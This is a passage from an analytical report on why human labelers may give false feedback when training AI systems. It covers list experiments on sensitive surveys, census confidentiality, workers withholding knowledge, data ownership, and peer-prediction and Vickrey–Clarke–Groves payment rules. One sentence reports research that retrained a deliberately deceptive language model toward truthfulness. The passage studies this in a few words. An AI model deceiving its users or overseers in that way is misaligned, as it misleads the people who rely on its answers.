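The results for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who had expected people to hide it. They caution that list experiments are too noisy to rule out bias, and that it is safer to conclude that average biases of 10 or 15 points are unlikely on most subjects. In 98 of the 264 experiments, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth.

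Small changes in wording can make a question sensitive. Blair and colleagues give the example of a survey of 1,927 Kenyans. The list counts imply that about 20% had received money from a party or politician, close to the share who said so when asked directly, and that about 23% had voted for someone because of such a payment, well above the share who said so directly. Respondents seem to have been willing to admit taking the money but not that it had influenced their vote. Labelers might similarly admit to disliking a developer but deny that this affects their ratings.

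### Surveys under authoritarian governments

Of the subjects in the review, support for authoritarian governments comes closest to the case of a distrusted collector. Citizens may suspect that the government will see their answers and punish them for the wrong ones, even if an independent company asks the questions. They also seem to misreport more, on average, than respondents asked about the other subjects. But the results vary widely, and researchers disagree about how much of the gap between direct and list estimates comes from fear and how much from the list format.

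The best test of that disagreement comes from Russia. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2015), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues worked with the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, to ask people how many politicians on a list they supported. Half the lists included Vladimir Putin alongside three others. In January 2015, 86% of respondents said they supported him when asked directly, while two versions of the list produced estimates of 81% and 79%.

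The researchers then ran a placebo experiment that replaced Putin with Fidel Castro. Russians had no obvious reason to lie about a former leader of Cuba, but the list still put his support at 51%, nine points below the direct question. The researchers call this *artificial deflation*, meaning that the longer list lowers the estimate for reasons unrelated to fear. For instance, a prominent figure might make the others on the list look worse by comparison. A second placebo used the statement that the respondent was over 55, and both methods gave about 28%. Deflation may therefore be a bigger problem for opinions of politicians than for plain facts.

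Floor effects were also a concern, because many Russians supported no politician on the list, and answering 0 on the longer list meant admitting that they didn't support Putin. If everyone who answered 1 really supported nobody on the list and was afraid to say so, Putin's true support could have been as low as 44%. Frye and colleagues considered this implausible, but an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for that risk.

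Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the work between 2020 and 2022, and report in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) that the lists now put Putin's support much further below the direct answers. Opposition had become more dangerous by then. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020 and was in prison from early 2021. However, the placebo gaps had also grown, so the larger gaps for Putin are not clear evidence of growing fear.

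| Survey | Politician | Direct question | List experiment | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Putin | 88% | 80% and 79% | 8 and 9 |
| March 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% and 44% | 23 and 19 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46% and 48% | 23 and 21 |
| June 2021 | Leonid Brezhnev, a former Soviet leader | 61% | 39% | 22 |
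| June 2021 | Pavel Grudinin, a Communist candidate | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Random answers can't fully explain these gaps, because they would pull every estimate towards 50%, and the list lowered the estimate of Grudinin's support from 30% to 18%. The use of politicians as the ordinary items doesn't explain the gaps either. In June 2022, the researchers also tried lists of everyday statements, such as one about reading newspapers, and the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

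If deflation is the same for every politician, subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves the part due to fear. For June 2022, that part is 7 points with the lists of politicians and −2 points with the lists of statements, neither distinguishable from zero. But deflation may vary. Lists including Navalny, whom people had good reason not to praise, gave estimates close to the direct answers. That could mean that his supporters weren't hiding, or that deflation cancelled out the support they hid. On balance, Frye and colleagues think Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, but they don't consider the matter settled.

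Estimates for China vary even more. *Making the List*, a study of political trust there, reports that Tang (2016) added a list experiment to a national face-to-face survey in 2012–13 and found distrust only 4 points higher than when people were asked directly. Some of the experiment's statements, such as going to a sports match once a week, were easy to check, so it hid people's answers less well. Interviewers also report that respondents in face-to-face list experiments sometimes count the items on their fingers, which makes their answers less private.

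Two online surveys in 2020, each of about 2,000 people, produced much larger gaps. About 94% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but the lists implied between 65% and 70%. For China's system of government, support was more than 85% when people were asked directly and just over 50% according to the lists. The list estimates may still be too high, because people who fear online surveillance might not trust a list either, or they may be too low, because the Russian lists produced gaps of the same size for Castro, whom respondents had no reason to fear.

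These surveys show that people may hide opinions from a powerful institution, but the size of the effect doesn't transfer to AI training. A government can imprison its critics, while a developer can usually do no more than fire them. A developer would still need the placebo, since comparing only a list with a direct question could lead it to mistake deflation for widespread lying.

### Auditing a feedback programme

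A developer could run a list experiment alongside its ordinary feedback to check whether labelers are hiding their views. Suppose it suspects that they avoid choosing answers that criticise their own government. An audit could have five steps:

1. Choose one sensitive comparison, such as a cautious answer and a critical answer to the same question, and show both answers to everyone in the audit.
2. Divide the labelers at random into three groups. One chooses between the answers in the usual way, with names attached. Another reads a list of ordinary statements, and the third reads the same list plus "I think the cautious answer is better."
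3. Repeat the procedure with a comparison nobody has reason to lie about, such as two soup recipes, as a placebo.
4. Ask a separate sample about each ordinary statement directly, to learn how many people would have to answer "none" or "all".
5. Compare the gap on the sensitive question with the gap on the placebo.

The placebo should closely resemble the sensitive item, since the Russian lists underestimated support for Castro but not the share of people over 55. Using separate groups also keeps the direct question from making people wary. In a pretest, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that people were more likely to refuse indirect questions about politics if they had already answered the direct one. This is a drawback for designs that ask everyone directly and then give the list only to those who didn't admit to the sensitive item. However, Blair and colleagues report that such designs can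 reduce the variance by 12% to 50%.

Suppose each group has 2,000 labelers. In the first group, 60% choose the cautious answer, while the list implies that 45% really prefer it. The gap is 15 points, with a margin of about 7 points if the counts have a standard deviation of 1. But the placebo list's estimate is 6 points below the direct answers about soup, so only 9 points of the gap look like misreporting. Subtracting one noisy estimate from another also widens the margin to about 9 points, so even after surveying 6,000 people, the developer can't rule out that nobody lied.

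The placebo adjustment also affects which answer should rank higher. A reward model trained on the ordinary feedback would score the cautious answer 0.41 higher than the critical one. Using the list estimate without the placebo adjustment, it would score the critical answer 0.20 higher. With the adjustment, 51% prefer the cautious answer and the two scores are almost equal. A developer that corrected its data without a placebo might therefore replace one wrong ranking with another.

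Even a perfect estimate would correct only the group's average. If 60% report preferring the cautious answer and 51% really do, 9 in every 100 labelers may have lied in its favour, or 20 may have lied in its favour and 11 the other way. The counts don't show who lied in either case. If all the lies favoured the cautious answer, every report in its favour has the same 85% chance of being honest. Giving all those reports less weight would penalise the honest majority along with the liars.

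The correction also applies to only one pair of answers. The developer could train the reward model on a 51% preference for that pair, but it has no such estimate for the thousands of other pairs in its data, and labelers may hide their real preferences more on some pairs than on others. The developer also cannot assume that false answers merely weaken the patterns a model learns. Lü and colleagues, who analysed political trust in China, found it hard to predict whether misreporting makes another factor's statistical effect look larger or smaller than it is.

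A broader statement, such as "I have sometimes chosen an answer I thought was worse", would cover more of the programme. Researchers could use it to estimate how many labelers had ever done this, but not how many of their comparisons were false. If only 3% of labelers had done it, a list experiment with a margin of error of 12 percentage points, or even 6, would be too imprecise to detect them.

List experiments are also poor at detecting whether a change has made people more honest. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 people in total, two groups must differ by more than 20 percentage points for a list experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer could instead assign a new privacy promise at random and compare direct answers. If the promise lowered the share choosing the cautious answer from 60% to 51%, about 500 people per group would be enough for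 the same 80% chance. This comparison would show that the promise changed people's answers, but not how far the new answers are from the truth.

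## Giving people less reason to misreport

Randomized response and list experiments work around people's reasons for lying. A collector can also try to remove those reasons before asking anything, by changing what it promises, who holds the answers, who gains from them and what it tells people about the risks. Most research on these choices comes from surveys, censuses and labour economics, and usually measures whether people respond rather than whether they answer truthfully.

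### When a promise of confidentiality helps

*Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) combined the results of earlier experiments on promises to keep survey answers confidential. Stronger promises improved response by a small but statistically significant amount when a survey asked for sensitive information, but did not improve it in general.

Promises of confidentiality can also raise suspicion. Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, describes three experiments with surveys on harmless subjects, in which more elaborate promises made people less willing to take part. They seem to have inferred that embarrassing questions were coming. In a telephone survey, people who were reminded of confidentiality left more questions unanswered than people who were not, although the difference was significant only for questions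 about income. A labeler who has to read two pages about data protection before comparing recipes might start to wonder what else the company records. For sensitive comparisons, one short promise at the start is probably safer than repeated reassurance.

People also have to believe the promise. In a 1976 trial census in Camden, New Jersey, about three fifths of respondents recalled hearing that the law protects census answers, but those who did were not significantly more likely to cooperate. The researchers suspected they should have asked whether people believed the promise. In a later survey, almost three quarters of participants thought a promise of confidentiality would make people more cooperative. Of those who disagreed, 44% said this was because nothing guarantees the promise. Mayer concludes that the Census Bureau should keep its promises brief and concentrate on earning trust.

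In one test of census forms, a notice that the law required a response increased the number of people who completed the form, while a different confidentiality promise and a message about the benefits of being counted had no effect. A developer could similarly get more ratings by making them a condition of payment, but people who would otherwise have skipped a question might then answer it falsely.

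### Fear of how a government will use the answers

The law requires the US Census Bureau to keep personal information confidential, but many people doubt that it will. In a study before the 2020 census, the bureau found that 34% of foreign-born respondents were very or extremely concerned that someone would use their answers against them, compared with 22% of other respondents.

In 2018 the US government announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. Researchers predicted that many immigrants would refuse to respond. One survey suggested that undocumented immigrants would be 55 percentage points less likely to take part. The Supreme Court ruled against the government in June 2019, and the government dropped the question a few days later.

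By then the Census Bureau had started an experiment, sending census forms to 480,000 homes and including the citizenship question on half of the forms, chosen at random. Brown and Heggeness (2024), in *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, linked the results to government records, so they had information about the people in each home even if no one replied.

The question lowered the overall response rate by only half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. But among households where someone had the kind of taxpayer number issued to noncitizens who can't get a Social Security number, the response rate fell by 11%, from 27.5% to about 24.4%. These households made up 2.4% of the sample, so this drop lowered the national rate by less than a tenth of a point. A developer that tracks only its overall completion rate could miss a similar drop among the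 people with the most to fear.

The question also affected people who did reply. Online respondents were 54% more likely to stop before finishing, though few in either group did. The gap between how many people they said lived in the home and how many they gave details for grew by 36%. Both versions had the same legal protection, so confidentiality was not enough to stop people from holding back.

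The experiment may understate what would happen in a real census. The government abandoned the question while the experiment was under way, and opponents had not organised a boycott. Some people may also have ignored both versions of the form because of the earlier announcement. But the predicted 55-point drop came from asking people what they would do, and such answers can greatly exaggerate what people do.

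Two other studies looked at people's answers. *Estimating the Effect of Asking About Citizenship on the U.S. Census* (Baum, Dietrich and colleagues) found, in a randomized survey of 9,035 people, that asking about citizenship made people skip more questions and report fewer Hispanic members of their household. *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* (Brown, Heggeness and colleagues) found that people listed as noncitizens in government records often skipped the citizenship question in another survey or gave an answer that conflicted with the records. Some of those records may have been out of date, but the conflicting answers are closer to evidence of false answers than a drop in response is.

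In September 2026 the Census Bureau again proposed asking about citizenship, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to The Census Project's *Census Bureau Announces Sweeping Changes to Decennial Census* (2026), the proposal would also leave noncitizens without a green card out of the count that determines each state's seats in Congress. That would give noncitizens a more specific reason to worry about the question than they had in 2019.

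A 2026 trial won't settle how people would react to a citizenship question. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) invited about 154,600 households in two southern cities to complete a 40-minute questionnaire that included one. Schneider (2026), in *Confusion and suspicion over 2026 census test questions in South Carolina city*, reports that some residents found the questionnaire confusing or intrusive, but they could have been objecting to any of its questions.

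AI developers can prevent some false feedback by not asking for information they don't need. A form that asks labelers for their nationality or union membership gives them a reason to worry about every answer that follows.

### Why workers hold back what they know

Confidentiality does little to reassure workers who fear replacement, because an AI can learn their skills without knowing their names. After their survey experiment on this fear, Cullen and colleagues modeled how such workers would behave and how different rules about data would affect them.

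The model has one firm, several workers and two periods. In the first period, the firm records people's work and each worker decides how much of their knowledge to use. The firm then trains an AI on the recordings. In the second period, it can use the AI in place of any worker with whom it can't agree on a wage. The firm can't demand particular knowledge in a contract, because it doesn't know what each worker knows, and neither side can commit to second-period wages in advance.

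What workers can earn depends on how much the firm would lose without them. If a worker produces *θ*, the AI would produce *α* in the same job, and the worker's bargaining power gets them a share *γ* of the gain from reaching a deal, then

second-period wage = *γ* × (*θ* − *α*),

or zero if the AI is at least as good as the worker.

For example, suppose three identical workers can each produce 100 per period and get half of the gain. Without AI, each earns 50 per period. Now suppose an AI copies whichever worker revealed the most and produces 1.2 times what that worker did. If the workers don't realise this and use all their knowledge, the AI can produce 120 and their second-period wage falls to zero.

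If they do realise it, they may hold back. Suppose each can hide 60% of what they know at no cost. If all three do, each produces only 40 in the first period, and the first wage falls to 20. The AI can then produce only 48, and their second-period wage is 26. They earn 46 in total, even less than the 50 they would have earned by hiding nothing. They hide their knowledge anyway because they have already agreed on the first wage when they decide how much to reveal, and revealing more would only reduce the second. The firm loses too, making 94 per worker compared with 100 if AI did not exist.

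In this example, a worker gains from hiding knowledge only if the others hide theirs too. If two workers reveal everything, the AI will be just as good whatever the third one does. More generally, Cullen and colleagues show that workers gain less by withholding when their colleagues contribute more. Whether workers withhold can therefore depend on what they expect of each other as well as of the firm.

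### Who should own the data

One solution is to let each worker decide whether to sell their data. The firm can then use a worker's data in the second period only if they reach a deal. Contributing knowledge no longer weakens a worker's own position, so workers can safely contribute everything they know.

But the workers compete with each other. In the example, the firm can turn down any one worker's price, because the data from the other two would produce an equally good AI. No single worker's data adds any value, so the second-period wage is zero again. Cullen and colleagues prove that with at least three identical workers whose data are perfect substitutes, individual ownership leaves every worker worse off than if there were no AI. This is true even if the workers have all the bargaining power.

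Collective ownership avoids this competition. The workers bargain as a single union, and if the talks fail, the firm has neither workers nor data. The union can therefore claim half of everything produced with the AI, which is 60 per worker in the second period.

| Who controls the data | Knowledge workers use in the first period | Each worker's pay over both periods | Firm's profit per worker over both periods |
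|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | All | 50 + 50 = 100 | 100 |
| The firm, and workers are unaware | All | 50 + 0 = 50 | 170 |
| The firm, and workers hold back | 40% | 20 + 26 = 46 | 94 |
| Each worker separately | All | 50 + 0 = 50 | 170 |
| The workers together | All | 50 + 60 = 110 | 110 |

Among surveyed workers who had watched the video about workers' data, about two thirds supported individual ownership and 46% supported collective ownership.

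The advantage of collective ownership depends on the union staying together. Suppose one worker can produce 100 and the other two only 60 each. The AI can produce 120 in every job with the best worker's data, but only 72 without it. If workers bargained separately, the best worker would earn 72 in the second period and the others nothing. An equal split of the union's share would give each worker 60, so the best worker would want to leave. The union could keep the best worker by paying them 80 and the others 50 each, but its members would have to agree on whose data was worth more. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could divide a union. They also note that the legal basis for workers' ownership may be hard to establish, because workers usually create the data with the firm's equipment and intellectual property.

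The union also needs to control all the useful data. If the firm can hire contractors elsewhere to produce equally good data, it can build the AI despite the union's refusal. This is a serious problem for labelers, since a developer can often recruit replacements in other countries.

Another assumption is that sharing knowledge takes no effort. A call-centre worker may share knowledge just by doing their job well, but comparing two long answers takes time. Labelers who receive an equal share of the proceeds regardless of their own work might be tempted to rush through the comparisons and rely on other people's work.

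In the model, false data is one more way to contribute less, but a false comparison does more harm than a missing one. The model also concerns people who want to protect their wages, and a share of the profits may not persuade someone who objects to what the system is for.

The field experiment that Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia registered in July 2026 could test some of these ideas. The consulting firm is inviting around 5,000 employees in about 300 teams to train AI coworkers, and the researchers expect 10% to 20% to respond. Employees in the group that gets credit can also take some intellectual property with them if they leave, a limited form of individual ownership. Separately, a random half of employees learn that the firm may combine similar AI coworkers and divide any credit according to contribution. The rest learn that they will compete over whose AI coworker is best.

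Employees can also make their decision depend on how many colleagues with similar expertise take part, so the researchers can see whether people are more willing to share when others do. The main outcome is whether employees sign up. The researchers also plan to measure how much training and data the employees provide, but not whether the knowledge they share is accurate.

### Risks that people can't judge

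People may also hold back because they don't know how likely a bad outcome is. Erlei and colleagues tested this by offering people a choice between two baskets of products in a simulated online shop. The standard basket earned them 20 coins. A basket personalised by an AI earned 35, but required them to share personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. A leak would raise a later price by 30 coins.

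Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a random surcharge instead of a leak. This let the researchers separate dislike of a leak from dislike of losing money.

When people knew the odds, about half chose the personalised basket, whether the danger was a leak or a surcharge. When the odds were vague, 56% chose it if the danger was a surcharge, compared with 42% if it was a leak of their answers about preferences and 34% if it was a leak of their age, gender and income. The difference between the two kinds of data was not statistically significant. On average the personalised basket was worth at least as much as the standard one, even if the chance of a leak was as high as 50%, so people who turned it down weren't just avoiding a bad bet.

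Participants had given their personal details before they learned about the leak, so they had no reason to falsify them. People who can still choose what to say might respond to a vague risk by lying instead of leaving.

The results suggest that a developer should describe the risks precisely. "Two people in the payments team can see your name, and we delete it after 30 days" gives a labeler specific claims to judge, unlike "We take your privacy seriously." The research on confidentiality promises also suggests keeping such statements short.

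Participants were also willing to pay for certainty. Erlei and colleagues offered them a label that would reveal unsafe systems and so remove the risk of a leak in a second round. People who had chosen the personalised basket bid an average of 17.7 coins, although the label could save them at most 15. The label in the experiment was always right, but the researchers note that real privacy labels, such as those in Apple's app store, sometimes differ from what companies do.

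### Promises that people can check

The bargaining example shows why a promise alone may fail. The firm makes 94 per worker if workers hold back and would make 100 if they trusted it not to build the AI, so it has a reason to promise not to. But once the workers have revealed everything, the firm would make 50 per worker in the second period by keeping its promise and 120 by breaking it. Workers who understand this will hold back despite the promise.

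An outside auditor could change that. The firm gains 70 per worker by breaking the promise, so if the auditor catches half of all violations, a penalty of more than 140 per worker would make cheating unprofitable. The workers would then have a reason to believe the firm even if they disliked it.

Other commitments deal with different fears, and each has weaknesses.

| Commitment | Fear it addresses | What can still go wrong |
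|---|---|---|
| An independent organisation keeps the names and passes on only the answers | Punishment for an answer | The developer puts pressure on that organisation, or recognises people from what they write |
| An outside auditor checks how the developer uses the answers | Secret uses | The auditor sees only part of the system, or finds a violation after the harm |
| The developer deletes names or answers by a fixed date | Later punishment or reuse | Copies survive, and a trained model keeps what it has learned |
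| Respondents' representatives can refuse a new use | Harm from what the whole group's answers make possible | The representatives have different interests from the people who answered |

Commitments can also make it harder to check the data. If the developer deletes every name immediately, it can't tell whether the same person keeps contradicting themselves. An independent custodian could solve this by giving each labeler a permanent code number and keeping the list that links numbers to names.

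A commitment is weaker if the collector, or someone above it, can withdraw it. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned several methods of protecting published statistics, including differential privacy, which adds random noise, and the swapping of records between similar households. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data from the Census Bureau* (2026) explains that the bureau had used one or the other in every census since 1990. It adopted differential privacy for 2020 after internal tests showed that outsiders could identify more than 52 million people by linking the 2010 results to commercial data.

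The order's stated aim was to make the statistics more accurate, and critics of the old methods say those methods distorted them. The law still requires confidentiality, so the bureau may publish less rather than expose people. But APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), a briefing from an association of data users, warns that the result will be less privacy, less usable data or both. The order also affects forthcoming results from the American Community Survey, whose respondents had answered before the rules changed. An AI developer's new owner or management could similarly change a privacy policy after labelers have finished their work. A contract that labelers can enforce, or a custodian that the developer can't dismiss, would make that harder. Software that randomizes answers before they leave a labeler's device protects them even if the policy changes later.

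It is less clear how much such commitments would make feedback more honest. None of the experiments on confidentiality or privacy risk tested whether people give more truthful preference comparisons when an outsider enforces a developer's promise than when they have only the developer's word.

A researcher could test the effect of telling labelers about an independent custodian by giving all of them that protection but explaining it to only a random half, the same design as for randomized response. If the explanation changed judgments of politically sensitive answers but not of harmless ones, fear had probably been distorting the sensitive judgments. The explanation could also raise suspicion, as elaborate promises did in the surveys.

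## Paying for truthful answers that cannot be checked

Confidentiality, ownership and audits reduce what people risk by answering honestly. A collector can also increase what they gain, by paying more for truthful answers than for false ones. This is easy when the collector already knows the right answer, but it can't check which of two jokes a labeler prefers. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules for such cases, which pay people based on how their answers relate to other people's.

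### Why agreement is the wrong thing to reward

The simplest rule pays labelers whenever they give the same answer as someone else. This turns the task into guessing what most people will say, as Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules. Someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a photograph can expect to earn more by labeling it just "lynx", because few others will know the species.

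*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives a numerical example that also fits labelers who rate an AI's answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose half the answers are good and half are poor. Labelers find a good answer acceptable 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time. A labeler who finds an answer unacceptable should suspect that it is poor, but there is still a 54% chance that the next labeler will find it acceptable. If labelers are paid only for agreeing with the next labeler, she should say "acceptable", and so should everyone else who finds the answer unacceptable.

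### Treating an answer as a prediction

Miller and his co-authors solve this by rewarding labelers for how well their answers predict someone else's. Their scheme has three steps:

1. The labeler reports "acceptable" or "unacceptable".
2. The collector calculates how likely another labeler is to say "acceptable", given that report. In the example, the probability is 71% after "acceptable" and 54% after "unacceptable".
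3. The collector looks at the other labeler's answer and pays more if the calculation gave that answer a high probability.

The payment must follow a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters earn most on average by stating the probabilities they believe. One such formula is the natural logarithm of the probability, plus a constant to keep payments positive. With a constant of $1.50, the labeler who finds the answer unacceptable expects

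1.50 + 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = $0.81

if she says so, and

1.50 + 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = $0.75

if she says "acceptable". Honesty now pays 6 cents more, even though the other labeler will probably disagree with her.

This holds only if she expects the other labeler to be honest. Honesty is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. In another equilibrium, everyone calls every answer acceptable and each labeler earns 1.50 + ln 0.71 = $1.16, compared with an average of $0.87 when everyone is honest.

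The collector also has to know the 85% and the 45%. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating such figures from past ratings, but the estimates would be misleading if many of those ratings were false.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids the need for such figures by asking each person for two things: their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The score for an answer is

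ln(share who gave it ÷ share whom people predicted would give it),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. People also earn a separate score for accurate predictions. Suppose 20% of labelers say they have deliberately chosen a worse output, and the average prediction was 10%. Each "yes" scores ln 2, or 0.69. If the average prediction for "no" was 90%, each "no" scores ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12.

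The rule relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who has chosen worse outputs on purpose will usually think this is more common than other people think it is, and so will expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. But the guarantee requires a very large number of people to answer each question, so the rule suits surveys better than preference comparisons, since only a few labelers might see each comparison.

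### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a rule that needs only ordinary answers and a few labelers per item. It pays for agreement on an item that two labelers have both judged, and subtracts the agreement between their answers to unrelated items. In the simplest version,

payment = 1 if their answers to the shared item match − 1 if their answers to two different items match.

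A labeler who approves everything earns nothing, because approving everything produces as much agreement on unrelated items as on shared ones. Two honest labelers, by contrast, might agree on 80% of shared items, while their answers to unrelated items match 50% of the time, as coin tosses would.

| First labeler | Second labeler | Match on shared item | Match on unrelated items | Expected payment for each |
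|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Always gives the same answer | Honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always gives the same answer | Does likewise | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Inverts every answer | Honest | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Inverts every answer | Inverts every answer | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |

A person who lies alone loses money, but two people who both reverse their answers earn as much as two honest people, because the reversal leaves every match unchanged. This is the identifiability problem again, so no formula based only on the answers can pay the honest pair more. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider it unnatural, risky and unlikely in practice that everyone would reverse their answers. That view is reasonable for a crowd that cares only about pay, since nobody has a reason to start.

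### Paying for preference comparisons

Truthful comparisons are harder to reward because they are related to one another. A labeler who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Earlier payment rules of this kind treated tasks as separate and alike. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on the relation between comparisons.

Suppose a labeler compares outputs A and B. The collector finds a third output, C, which a second labeler has compared with B and a third labeler has compared with A. If the first labeler prefers A, that is evidence that A is good and B is poor, so C should do better against B than against A. So if she reports A, she gains $1 if the second labeler chose C over B and loses $1 if the third chose C over A. If she reports B, she loses $1 in the first case and gains $1 in the second.

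In the simplest case, all labelers would rank the outputs identically, and C is equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst of the three. If A is better than B, C beats B two times in three and beats A one time in three. An honest report therefore earns an average of 2/3 − 1/3 of a dollar, or about 33 cents, and a false report loses the same amount on average.

The proof allows for honest mistakes but assumes *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, an even larger majority prefers A to C. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. The proof also assumes that labelers have broadly similar tastes and care only about their pay. Chen, Feng and Yu warn that the assumption of similar tastes may fail for political opinions, where a labeler whose pay depends on people from the opposing camp could gain by misreporting. They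 also exclude people who want to distort the ranking, so the proof leaves out much of what a distrustful labeler might do.

They tested the rule on existing data in which 249 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi, choosing a group whose rankings fitted the assumptions fairly well. Over 75% of people would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But the researchers calculated these payments afterwards, and the people ranking sushi didn't know about the rule, so the test doesn't show whether it would make anyone more honest.

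Paying for agreement alone can be enough to encourage honest answers when people rank several outputs. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that pays labelers for each pair of outputs that they and another labeler put in the same order. For example, two people who rank three outputs A, B, C and A, C, B agree on two of the three pairs. Labelers have no reason to guess the majority's ranking instead of giving their own if they know nothing in advance about which output others will favour, because their own judgment is then the best available guide to other people's. The rule also suits people who dislike risk, because honesty improves the whole range of likely payments as well as the average.

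But labelers could all rank the outputs alphabetically and agree on every pair. The proof that honesty pays best excludes such outside cues.

### Trials with people

Few researchers have tested whether these payments make people more truthful. Lehmann finds the evidence generally weak and does not yet recommend the methods for use in science, policy or business. One reason is that most of the rules are too complicated to explain to the people they are supposed to motivate.

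Some studies suggest that payment can improve answers. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, with a third of the items invented. People who were paid based on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. Karger and colleagues, whose 2021 work Lehmann reviews, gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. Those whose pay depended on predicting the forecasts of a skilled group were more accurate than those with no such incentive. Neither study shows that payment would lead people who are hostile to the collector to answer truthfully.

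Lehmann also cites a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues as evidence of collusion. Players paid by peer prediction learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, whereas most players told the truth without it. A collector whose labelers are mostly honest could therefore make its data worse by paying them this way.

The method may suit AI models better than people, since training can adjust a model to a payment rule that would be hard to explain to a person. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer-prediction scores to retrain a language model that had been made deceptive, and recovered most of its lost truthfulness. They think the biggest barrier to practical use is the assumption that all participants start with the same beliefs. Labelers who distrust the collector may well expect their peers to answer differently than other labelers do.

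### Charging people for their effect on others

Peer prediction assumes that people don't care what the collector does with their answers. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* mechanism is a payment scheme that assumes they do. The collector asks people how much each possible result is worth to them, chooses the result with the highest total, and charges each person for the value that everyone else loses because of their report.

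Suppose three hospital departments share an AI system that can write either detailed or brief notes. Detailed notes are worth $50,000 to the nurses. Brief notes are worth $30,000 to the surgeons and $10,000 to the administrators. If everyone reports these values honestly, detailed notes win by $50,000 to $40,000. The nurses then pay $40,000, which is what the surgeons and administrators would have gained from brief notes if the nurses had not taken part.

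If the surgeons claim that brief notes are worth $60,000 to them, brief notes win. Their report then costs the nurses $50,000 and gains the administrators $10,000, so the surgeons owe the $40,000 difference for something worth $30,000 to them. They would have done better to tell the truth. The same reasoning works whatever the others report, so each group has reason to be honest even if it expects the others to lie.

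*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, a 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues, applies this idea to training. Each group supplies a reward model that represents its preferences, and the developer trains one language model to serve the groups' combined interests. Sun and colleagues show that groups can usually gain by misreporting their preferences if there are no payments, and they design charges that make honesty the best choice. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, applies related payment rules to advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's replies. Its method selects among possible replies without retraining the model.

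These charges suit organisations that buy influence over a system better than they suit labelers, who expect wages. They also fail when people coordinate their lies. If the surgeons and the administrators each claim $60,000, either claim alone is enough for brief notes to win, so neither department's report changes the result and neither pays anything.

Hostile participants are a further problem, even when they answer truthfully. If someone truthfully reports that a broken system would be worth $10,000 to them, they have followed the rules, and the mechanism counts that $10,000 as a benefit of breaking the system.

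### The bonus needed to outweigh a wish to distort

A large enough payment can outweigh an outside interest, and Miller and colleagues propose multiplying all payments until it does. The Dasgupta–Ghosh example shows how much this could cost. Let *B* be the money at stake in each match, so that an honest labeler expects 0.3*B* and a lone inverter expects −0.3*B*. If a false answer is worth *w* to the labeler for other reasons, honesty pays when

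0.6*B* > *w*, or *B* > *w*/0.6.

*w* may be tiny for someone who only wants to steer a system that learns from a large crowd. The labeler in the earlier example, who valued a one-point shift in their own rating at 10 cents, would need only about 17 cents at stake. But suppose a customer-support worker would lose $30,000 if the finished system replaced them, and believes that each false comparison lowers the chance of this by 1 in 10,000. A false answer is then worth $3 to them, so the stake has to exceed $5.

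An honest labeler would earn an average of $1.50 per comparison at that stake. But about one comparison in ten would leave them owing $5, because their answers matched on the unrelated items but not on the shared one. Adding a flat $5 to every payment prevents these debts but raises the average cost to $6.50, several times the roughly $1 that a human judgment can cost now.

Distrust increases the stake further. If the labeler thinks that a share *q* of the others are inverting their answers, and that the collector will apply the payments with probability *r*, the condition becomes

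*B* > *w* / (0.6 × *r* × (1 − 2*q*)).

| What the labeler believes | Stake needed if a false answer is worth 10 cents | Stake needed if it is worth $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else is honest and the collector will pay | $0.17 | $5.00 |
| A fifth of the others invert | $0.28 | $8.33 |
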